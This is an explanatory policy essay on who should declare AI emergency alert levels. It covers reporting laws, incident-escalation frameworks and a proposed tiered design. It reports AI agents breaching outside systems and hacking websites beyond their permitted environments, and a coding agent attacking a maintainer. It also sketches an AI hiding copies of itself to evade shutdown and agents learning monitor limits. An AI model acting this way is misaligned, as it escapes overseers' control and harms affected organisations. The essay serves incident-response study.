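On 18 August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal hacking tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also isolated its research systems more strictly and began rewriting its safety rules.

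In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

OpenAI ordered both pauses itself, but it is less clear which of its employees can order the next one. If only the chief executive can, a night-shift engineer has to wake him or find someone who can reach him. If several engineers can each order a pause, their authority is closer to a shift manager's.

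The answer matters more now because OpenAI can carry out a halt order much faster than before. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of the order. Of the five parts of delay, this shortens only the response. If monitors take an hour to flag a problem, and staff spend forty minutes working out what it means and another twenty finding someone with authority, the job stops two hours and 35 seconds after the trouble began. The system also can't recall anything the model has already sent out.

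OpenAI has also put money into detection. Its new monitoring has a 20% computing overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, which limits such monitoring.

That month, a few days before OpenAI's first pause, Anthropic argued that it did not need to slow down as long as its existing safeguards held. The two companies had different models and incidents, so they could both have been right. But no outside body had the job of comparing their reasons, and each company decided for itself how serious its situation was.

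### Noticing an incident and telling outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking ability. METR published an independent investigation in August, so outsiders knew about the break-in within two months.

The other case took longer to come out. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in the magazine Information Age, reports that OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, between nine weeks and four months later depending on the exact dates.

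These months of delay could have come from slow detection, slow notification or both. If OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach in June, nearly all the delay was in notification. If it noticed only in September, the delay was in detection, and a faster reporting rule would not have helped. A proper account of either incident needs the dates when it began, when an employee first saw signs of it, and when the affected organisation learned of it.

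Incidents may be detected late. Mowshowitz reports that in one of Anthropic's own tests, its AI had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic discovered this only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records, so nobody responsible for declaring an emergency could have acted on the incidents when they happened.

### The legal clocks

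Several laws now limit how long a company may take to report a serious AI incident. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines.

| Rule | Type of incident | Limit for the first report |
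|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model | 5 days |
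| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm | 15 days |

These laws set deadlines for reporting, but none of them requires anyone to declare a tier. They resemble the US nuclear rules before 2011, which set a deadline for notification but not for declaring an emergency level.

The limits are also hard to compare because they start at different points. California's fifteen days run from when the company discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law in December 2025. Suppose staff notice something odd on 20 March and conclude on 5 April that it was a critical safety incident. If "discovery" means the day they noticed, California's report is due on 4 April and New York's is due on 8 April, despite the much shorter limit. When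 the limit runs from the company's own conclusion, a slower investigation delays the deadline.

Many incidents may not qualify as critical safety incidents under SB 53. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the files that make up the model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same is true of a loss of control. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

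The engineer described at the beginning finds unexplained copies of the company's model on another firm's servers. If nobody has been hurt, it is doubtful that SB 53 requires the company to report this. The EU code would probably give the company five days to report it. Neither specifies whether the engineer should shut anything down or whom to alert.

OpenAI has an incident response plan for triage, investigation and outside reporting, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Automated monitoring, employees or users can raise an incident, and response teams assess its scope and contain it. But the framework that describes this plan mainly covers models OpenAI has released. OpenAI applies its risk process to internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. Both of OpenAI's 2026 pauses followed the behaviour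 of research models.

SB 53 may still affect classification indirectly. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that places a model in a risk category may have a legal duty to apply the safeguards it promised for that category. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. Enforcing the law could make companies keep their promises, but it could also make companies slower to place a model in a high category.

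### RAND's finding, a year later

In July 2025 the research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, about emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that company safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and that there were "no clear thresholds" for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

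A counterexample to that finding would be a published rule that describes an incident, names a person who decides whether the rule applies, and sets a response. Nothing described so far quite meets that standard. Capability thresholds apply to models rather than incidents. The California and New York laws do cover incidents, but the response they require is a report. OpenAI can halt a job in seconds, but has not tied the halt order to a public list of conditions. Anthropic's research threshold comes closest to an AI alert level, because the second way to meet it depends on a trend rather than one model's abilities. However, the company was still working out the implications when it announced that the threshold had been met.

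Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, reached a similar view of the companies' policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and commitments to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards. But they had no explicit triggers or response protocols for several less clear-cut situations, such as when a model copies itself out of the company's control but can't improve itself further, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Mengesha argues that in a crisis, the companies and governments involved might be discussing their responses with each other for the first time.

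The evidence on governments is similar but less direct. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Emergency response and learning from incidents were among the most evident gaps. The assessment left out military uses and could not count any secret government plans. Still, a secret threshold would be of little use to an engineer at a private company deciding whether to call.

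RAND's finding therefore still seems to hold for public, shared thresholds. It may be out of date for individual companies' internal procedures, because OpenAI, at least, has changed its own a good deal since July 2025.

### What governments can escalate

The European Commission has the most explicit powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale in the EU. It could use these powers to regulate the market after an incident, but they do not make anyone responsible for declaring an emergency within a set time.

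In the United States, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. An auditor checking a company's controls could find that it had mishandled an escalation, but the role does not give the auditor authority to declare an emergency level.

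The United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents after a summit in September, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could save hours once someone decides to use it. Each government still has to settle which official decides, and whether a company that finds the problem first must tell that official.

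## Who should declare AI alert levels

If 1,000 AI agents began acting outside the environment their developer had permitted, someone would have to decide whether this was an emergency. No public rule yet specifies who should decide. In a hypothetical case that illustrates the possible effect of a slow decision, all 1,000 agents keep running and nobody intervenes before a declaration. One agent-hour is one agent running for one hour.

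| Time before the declaration | Where a limit of this length applies today | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Declaring an emergency at a US nuclear plant | 250 agent-hours |
| 24 hours | Reporting an imminent risk of death or serious injury in California | 24,000 agent-hours |
| 72 hours | Reporting a critical safety incident in New York, from January 2027 | 72,000 agent-hours |
| 15 days | Reporting other critical safety incidents in California | 360,000 agent-hours |

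The AI limits apply to reporting, and developers may contain an event long before they report it. If a developer ordered a halt immediately and its system took 35 seconds to stop the agents, as OpenAI's can, the exposure would be about 10 agent-hours, even if the report took two weeks. The large figures apply to a developer that waits for someone else to decide or can't reach the agents.

Counting agent-hours also gives every hour equal weight. An agent that steals a password file may do most of its damage in a minute, while agents that copy themselves do more damage each hour as their number grows. If that number doubled every six hours, the exposure at 24 hours would be about 130,000 agent-hours instead of 24,000, but the exposure at 15 minutes would hardly change.

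Speed therefore matters a lot, but a fast declarer is little use without access to the warning signs. It also matters whether the declarer gains by staying quiet and whether others accept its right to decide. Rival companies may be running similar agents, and someone may need the power to make those companies act.

### Six candidates

A **duty officer at the developer** would be the AI counterpart of a nuclear shift manager, on shift at the monitoring desk and free to declare an alert level without calling anyone. The duty officer sees the logs first and could act while the exposure is still in the hundreds of agent-hours. The main objection is that a fairly junior employee would have to interrupt work that the company's most senior people care about a great deal. Some duty officers would do it, but a safety system shouldn't depend on all of them being brave enough.

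**Company leadership** has the authority the duty officer lacks. A chief executive can stop a training run, delay a release and call a minister, and is hard for subordinates to overrule. But executives have the most to lose from a declaration, because they answer for the company's revenue and competitive position. They also usually hear about an incident only after several other people have discussed it.

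An **outside evaluator** such as METR has the technical skill to question a company's account and no product to protect. METR's November review showed readers more clearly than Anthropic's own public report how close the company was to its research threshold. However, METR worked on the question for eleven weeks and saw the internal data only because Anthropic allowed it. Such an evaluator can check a judgment made over weeks but would probably learn of a fast incident after it was over.

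Only a **national agency** could order every developer in a country to act, if the law let it. It could also compare reports from several companies with secret intelligence. Agencies can move quickly when they already have the power. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which shut US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. But aviation officials could see the planes on radar, while an AI agency would mostly know what companies told it. An agency can also come under political pressure to keep quiet about problems at a domestic company the government favors.

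An **international expert panel** makes the most sense where governments distrust each other. If a US agency announced that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model, the Chinese government might dismiss it as an attack on a competitor. A panel that included Chinese experts would be harder to dismiss. The objection is that panels are slow, as the record of the WHO's committees shows. A panel would also depend on governments for evidence, and it could only advise them.

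An **automatic trip** acts within seconds, and career concerns can't delay it. But it responds only to what its designers thought to measure. An agent could do harm without exceeding any limit, and a capable one might work out where the limits are. If the designers set the limits cautiously to allow for this, the trip will often stop harmless work, and staff will be tempted to loosen them.

| Candidate | Access to signals | Speed | Conflict of interest | Legitimacy | Power to compel rivals |
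|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officer | Best, for the company's own models | Minutes | Works for the developer | Weak outside the company | None |
| Company leadership | Good, once someone briefs them | Minutes to days | Severe | Moderate inside, weak outside | None |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the company or the law allows | Weeks | Smaller, unless the developer is the client | Technical standing only | None |
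| National agency | Second-hand, plus intelligence | Hours, if someone staffs it overnight | Political | Strong at home | Strong, if the law grants it |
| International panel | Mostly third-hand | Days to months | National loyalties | Broadest | None |
| Automatic trip | Only what it measures | Seconds | Lies with whoever sets the limits | Depends on who approved it | Only where the law makes rivals install one |

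No candidate does well in every column. The duty officer and the trip are fast enough for the 1,000 agents but have no authority over other companies. The agency could have that authority, but it depends on those companies for information. This is a good reason to divide the decision by tier instead of looking for one ideal declarer.

### Joint declarations and the antitrust suit

A company can't make its rivals stop work, but companies could declare an emergency together and agree to stop the same kind of work. In the United States, doing so now carries a legal risk.

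On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this reduced the value of their subscriptions. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

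Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each responded in agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement by senior staff at several companies, who acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

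The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. They complain that the companies instead agreed to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

Amodei had anticipated this difficulty, and his essay asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Fortune reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. His administration did agree on voluntary safety commitments with the companies later that month.

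The suit may well fail, since it is far from clear that praising a competitor's essay amounts to a deal, but it could still slow a joint declaration. One company might discover at two in the morning that its agents are in other firms' systems, and want three rivals to halt similar agents. If the four companies agreed by phone to stop for a week, they would have done something close to what the plaintiffs allege. A cautious company would consult its lawyers before joining the call, and the agents would run for another 1,000 agent-hours during each hour of delay.

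Companies could reduce the risk by separating the warning from the response. The first company would send its rivals the facts, such as how the agents got out and what traces to look for, and each rival would decide alone whether to stop. That looks much more like the individual restraint the plaintiffs accept, though a court could still ask whether the companies had an understanding. Each rival would also be free to carry on. An agency with legal power to order a halt would avoid both problems, because the companies would be obeying an order.

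### What should count as an emergency

Whoever declares will need criteria, and researchers have made more progress on those than on the choice of declarer. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The assessor works through them in order:

1. **Cause:** did AI help to cause the incident, and how sure is the assessor?
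2. **Scope:** does existing law exclude this kind of incident, as it often does for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation:** did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did a model's weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control?
4. **Pattern:** does the incident share a root cause with others within a set period, so that the assessor should judge them together?
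5. **Harm:** what kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread:** does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. **Irreversibility:** will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". An alert means countries should share information or offer help, and a discarded incident needs no international response.

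The three immediate triggers are the most useful part for a declarer who must act quickly, because they don't require proof of harm. A developer can often tell that a model's weights have been stolen but can't see what the thief does with them. If the developer waits for confirmed harm, it may be too late to intervene. Gomez and colleagues took the idea for these triggers from the short list of diseases that countries must always report to the WHO.

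They tested the criteria on ten incidents, asking at which step each would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They also varied the details of the incidents to see what would change the result.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Chinese-linked hackers using Claude Code for espionage; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns paid for by Russian military intelligence; a network of websites seeding chatbots' training data with Russian propaganda |
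| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. Harm that builds up across many people was harder to assess. Grok produced about 6,700 deepfakes an hour at the peak, but no single image would have counted as severe. The pattern criterion let the team assess the images together, and they report that the case then met the severity criterion. But they also found that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached Level 4 in any one category of harm. The decisions to escalate these two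 cases seem to have depended partly on the team's judgment that the total harm was severe.

The coding agent case shows a difficulty in using the criteria at a monitoring desk. The team chose it as an example of loss of control, which is one of the immediate triggers, yet it produced only an alert. An alert is probably right for an agent that wrote something nasty about a volunteer, but the result suggests that two duty officers could read "loss of developer control" quite differently. The same question arises with the 1,000 agents, because a developer that can halt them within a minute has arguably not lost control.

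The designers tested the criteria on ten incidents that they chose and judged themselves. Such a test can reveal gaps, but it can't show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the incidents differently.

Gomez and colleagues also do not name a declarer, and their own findings show why the choice is hard. Developers hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least reason to report it. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and use it to argue for mandatory reporting. But in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a shorter account of the work, Gomez and Machado say that intelligence services and journalists found some state-run influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems. A rule that let only developers declare would miss such cases.

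Ortega, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines an incident differently. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. If the developer had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert attack the electricity grid, and then found someone using it to plan an attack on a substation, it would have to report that.

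This makes the developer do much of the thinking in advance, as the people who write nuclear criteria do. For the 1,000 agents, a claim that agents cannot leave their environment would fail as soon as one of them left, and nobody would need to debate how much harm it had done. But the developer writes its own criteria and has a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that an agency could review the claims before release. He leaves open how strong the evidence against a claim must be, which a duty officer would struggle to decide.

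### Automatic measures and authorised steps

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the response to an incident. Its framework covers only extreme events, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It divides the manageable events into two types that need different responses.

A loss of control can be accidental, with no system trying to escape. For example, trading agents might react to each other faster than people can follow. Cutting the connection between the agents ends the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt a stock market during a crash. Engineers can reset the breakers quickly once they have found the fault.

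In an adversarial loss of control, where an AI system is working against the people trying to stop it, the framework calls for deliberate steps of increasing severity, with more senior people authorising each one. Every step stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: authorised steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious limits on infrastructure | Kill switches, isolated environments, required human checks | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the threat |
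| 1: significant limits | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency controls on computing power | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

The split is sensible for a trip that stops one job. It is less clear above Class 0, because a regulator must order an emergency regulatory shutdown, or at least have approved the automatic rule beforehand. At Class 2, Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable. Cutting off power and networks could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so a faulty sensor should not be able to trigger it.

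As a rule of thumb, Gruetzemacher also suggests moving up a class when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the next class of measures would do. A declarer would at least know what to weigh, though both figures would be very hard to estimate during an incident.

The framework doesn't cover detection or verification, including who decides which type of event is under way. Our duty officer might see the 1,000 agents passing messages to each other and not know whether they were stuck in a loop or planning something. If the rule gave accidental events to one declarer and adversarial events to another, the two might spend the first hour arguing about which of them should declare it. It would be safer to stop the agents the same way in either case and consider the type of event later, when deciding whether it is safe to restart them.

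That later decision could be difficult. Gruetzemacher describes an adversarial system that hides copies of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and revives it once governments relax their measures. This scenario is speculative, but it is a good argument for strict conditions on lowering the alert level, because an AI system, unlike a flood or a leaking reactor, may react to the announcement that the emergency is over.

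### Telling the government

Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would notify a government agency immediately after discovering an incident, and no later than 24 hours afterwards. Both sides would have named contacts, and a telephone line could be open day and night. The agency would then coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. Afterwards, it could investigate the model and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

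Ortega defends the 24-hour limit partly by comparing it with reporting rules in other fields. US laboratories have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health that a genetically engineered organism has escaped containment. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, depending on severity, and aircraft operators must report an accident immediately. A day gives the developer time to consult experts and check the event against its national security case. That seems fine for a near miss, but the nuclear and aviation rules are better models when agents are still running. In 24 hours, a thousand agents would run for a combined 24,000 hours, which is a lot to allow for consultation.

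The proposal makes the developer responsible for notification and the agency responsible for coordination, but it doesn't establish who declares an emergency. The 24-hour clock starts when the developer decides that it has discovered an incident. The agency decides whether containment is appropriate, with no deadline. Ortega also limits the proposal to publicly released systems, while noting that developers could write the same kind of case for internal use. If the 1,000 agents belonged to a research model, as in OpenAI's September incident, the 24-hour rule would not apply.

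OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law published in June, also gives nobody the power to declare an emergency. It states that democratic governments, rather than any single company, should make decisions about the pace of AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards. But CAISI would not approve or block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents involving deployed models. The blueprint calls for coordinated responses to serious incidents and for legal certainty when companies share safety information, which might help with the antitrust problem.

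Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that much of OpenAI's blueprint relies on measurements and definitions that do not exist yet. Experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or the speed at which AI improves itself, and the blueprint does not define a critical safety incident. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Khan contrasts the blueprint with a plan that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. That would give the government real power to compel companies, but only over releases, so it would not by itself put anyone in charge of responding to an incident.

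China has more of the structure in place. Its national emergency plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics since February 2025. Official guidance from September 2025 defines four severity levels for incidents at generative AI services and uses the four phases of the country's general emergency system, from prevention to recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a legal duty for developers to publish capability thresholds and plan safeguards for each.

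During an emergency, developers would restrict access to the dangerous model, and the companies that rent out computing power could cut off the hardware it needs to spread. Zhang and colleagues do not say who would declare the emergency or order those companies to act, but they focus mainly on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

They also describe a case in which the Chinese government did act. In early 2026, many Chinese companies and local governments began using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Central regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies because they were worried about data security. So a national authority can compel many organisations at once without waiting for the developer to admit a problem. But the risk was fairly ordinary, and the regulators could see it from outside.

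### An illustrative design

The following design is an untested illustration built around the 1,000 agents, and its time limits are judgments. The declarer for each tier is whoever has the information and power needed at that stage.

| Tier | Criterion | Declarer | Clock start | Limit | Who can step down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Watch | A credible sign that an agent has left its permitted environment | Developer's duty officer | The sign reaches the monitoring desk | 15 minutes | Company safety lead |
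| 2: Containment | A second source confirms the sign, or nobody can rule it out within the limit | Developer's duty officer | The same moment as for Tier 1 | The same 15 minutes | Safety lead, with the national agency's consent |
| 3: National emergency | Agents or copies are running where the developer cannot stop them | National agency's duty officer | A report from any source reaches the agency | 1 hour | Head of the agency, after an outside evaluator has checked |
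| 4: Infrastructure emergency | Containment requires cutting networks or power that the public needs | Head of government or a named deputy | The agency asks for a decision | 2 hours | Head of government, who must review it every day |

Before any of these tiers, an automatic trip would halt a job when an agent contacted a system outside its permitted list, and restarting the job would require two people. Tier 1 would keep the job stopped, preserve the logs and call in a few engineers. At Tier 2, the developer would stop related jobs, cancel the agents' passwords and tell the agency within 15 minutes of declaring. Tier 3 would let the agency order other developers and cloud companies to search for the agents and shut them down.

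Company executives could raise a tier but could not stop the duty officer from declaring one. An international panel would review any Tier 3 or 4 declaration within 48 hours and publish its opinion, much as the WHO's committee did after the 2026 Ebola declaration. The declaration would not need the panel's prior agreement.

Suppose the first sign of the 1,000 agents reaches the desk at 02:00 and the trip has failed. The duty officer declares Tier 2 and halts the job by 02:15, which limits exposure to 250 agent-hours. If the halt doesn't work because the agents are already running on other companies' machines, the agency hears by 02:30 and must declare Tier 3 by 03:30. Exposure by then is 1,500 agent-hours, one-sixteenth of what it would be after a day. The other companies would still need time to carry out the order.

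The design cannot address agents that nobody notices. If 1,000 agents ran undetected for a week, they would add 168,000 agent-hours before any clock started. The design could also miss an event spread across several companies. If ten companies each had 100 stray agents, ten duty officers might each declare a Watch and treat it as minor. The agency should therefore automatically receive a copy of every Tier 1 declaration, so that someone can apply the pattern criterion from Gomez and colleagues.

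Tier 3 has no expiry date, although end dates are a good default for most emergencies, because a hidden copy of the AI could wait until a date it knew about. At Tier 4, however, the shutdown itself would continuously hurt people, so the head of government has to decide each day whether to continue it.

### A speed-up with no first minute

The design does badly when AI research accelerates gradually, because no single event, such as an agent leaving its environment, sets off an alarm. Each night's duty officer sees nothing that the previous night's officer didn't.

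In an invented example, a company's threshold for declaring is progress at twice its old pace. The best estimate is 1.5 times the old pace in January, give or take 0.4, and it rises by 0.1 each month. The top of the range reaches two in February, the best estimate in June and the bottom of the range in October. A cautious company would declare in February, while one that wanted proof could wait eight months longer without misreading the data.

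Gomez and colleagues offer a partial answer, developed for lasting harms such as the effect of chatbots on users' mental health. They borrow a method from banks, which accept some fraud as normal and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An abnormal change in the rate of harm triggers escalation, so nobody has to identify when the harm began. This requires standard definitions, continuous monitoring and agreed tolerances, in that order.

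For the research speed-up, deadlines could run from the first day of each month, when the developer would freeze its figures and send them to an outside evaluator. The evaluator would have 14 days to publish a range for the speed-up, and would declare a Watch when the top of the range reached two. When the best estimate reached two, the national agency would have another 14 days to decide whether to declare a higher tier with stronger safeguards. In the example, the Watch would come by 15 March and the agency's decision by 29 July.

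| Tier for a slow speed-up | Declarer | Clock start | Limit | Who can step down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Outside evaluator | Monthly freeze of the figures | 14 days | Evaluator, after three months below the line |
| Higher tier | National agency | Evaluator's report | 14 days | Agency, after publishing its reasons |

The duty officer has no role here. The evaluator was too slow for the runaway agents but is the best first declarer in this case, where a month's delay matters much less. The developer's conflict of interest matters more, because there is plenty of time for it to influence the wording. If every company should slow down, an agency can also require that without the companies having to agree among themselves.

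The weak point is the measurement. If the estimated range is as wide as METR's for Anthropic, the top of the range could stay above two for years, and the Watch would become as meaningless as a terrorism alert that is never lowered. The evaluator would also need a legal right to the data, since a company could otherwise withdraw access as the figures approached the threshold.

### The case against dividing the decision this way

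A fair objection is that the design chooses who declares alerts before anyone knows what they should look for. A nuclear shift manager works from criteria that engineers set in advance, and AI developers have nothing comparable. Gomez and colleagues themselves argue that definitions and data must come before triggers, and Khan makes a similar point about federal law.

The authority to declare an alert quickly may be of little use without good criteria. Agents probably contact unexpected systems for ordinary reasons all the time. If a desk received 40 such signs a day and one in 2,000 was serious, the duty officer would face a real emergency about once every 50 days, after nearly 2,000 false alarms. Staff would soon stop looking carefully, as the nurses in Adelaide may have done. On this view, companies should spend the money on better detection first and leave the decisions to executives,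 who at least understand what a halt would cost.

The objection is weaker for the two lower tiers. A Watch only keeps one job stopped and wakes a few engineers, so poor criteria are tolerable for a while, and the engineers would need the record of false alarms to improve them. Leaving the decision to executives would not produce better criteria either, and the people applying the poor ones would be those with the most to lose.

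The objection is strong when applied to Tier 3. An agency that could stop rival companies' work on the basis of a vague phrase such as "loss of control" might do great damage with one mistake, and companies would have good grounds to fight the order in court. A narrower power would be a better start at that tier. The agency could require developers and cloud companies to search their systems and report back within hours, and could order a halt only where a search found the agents.
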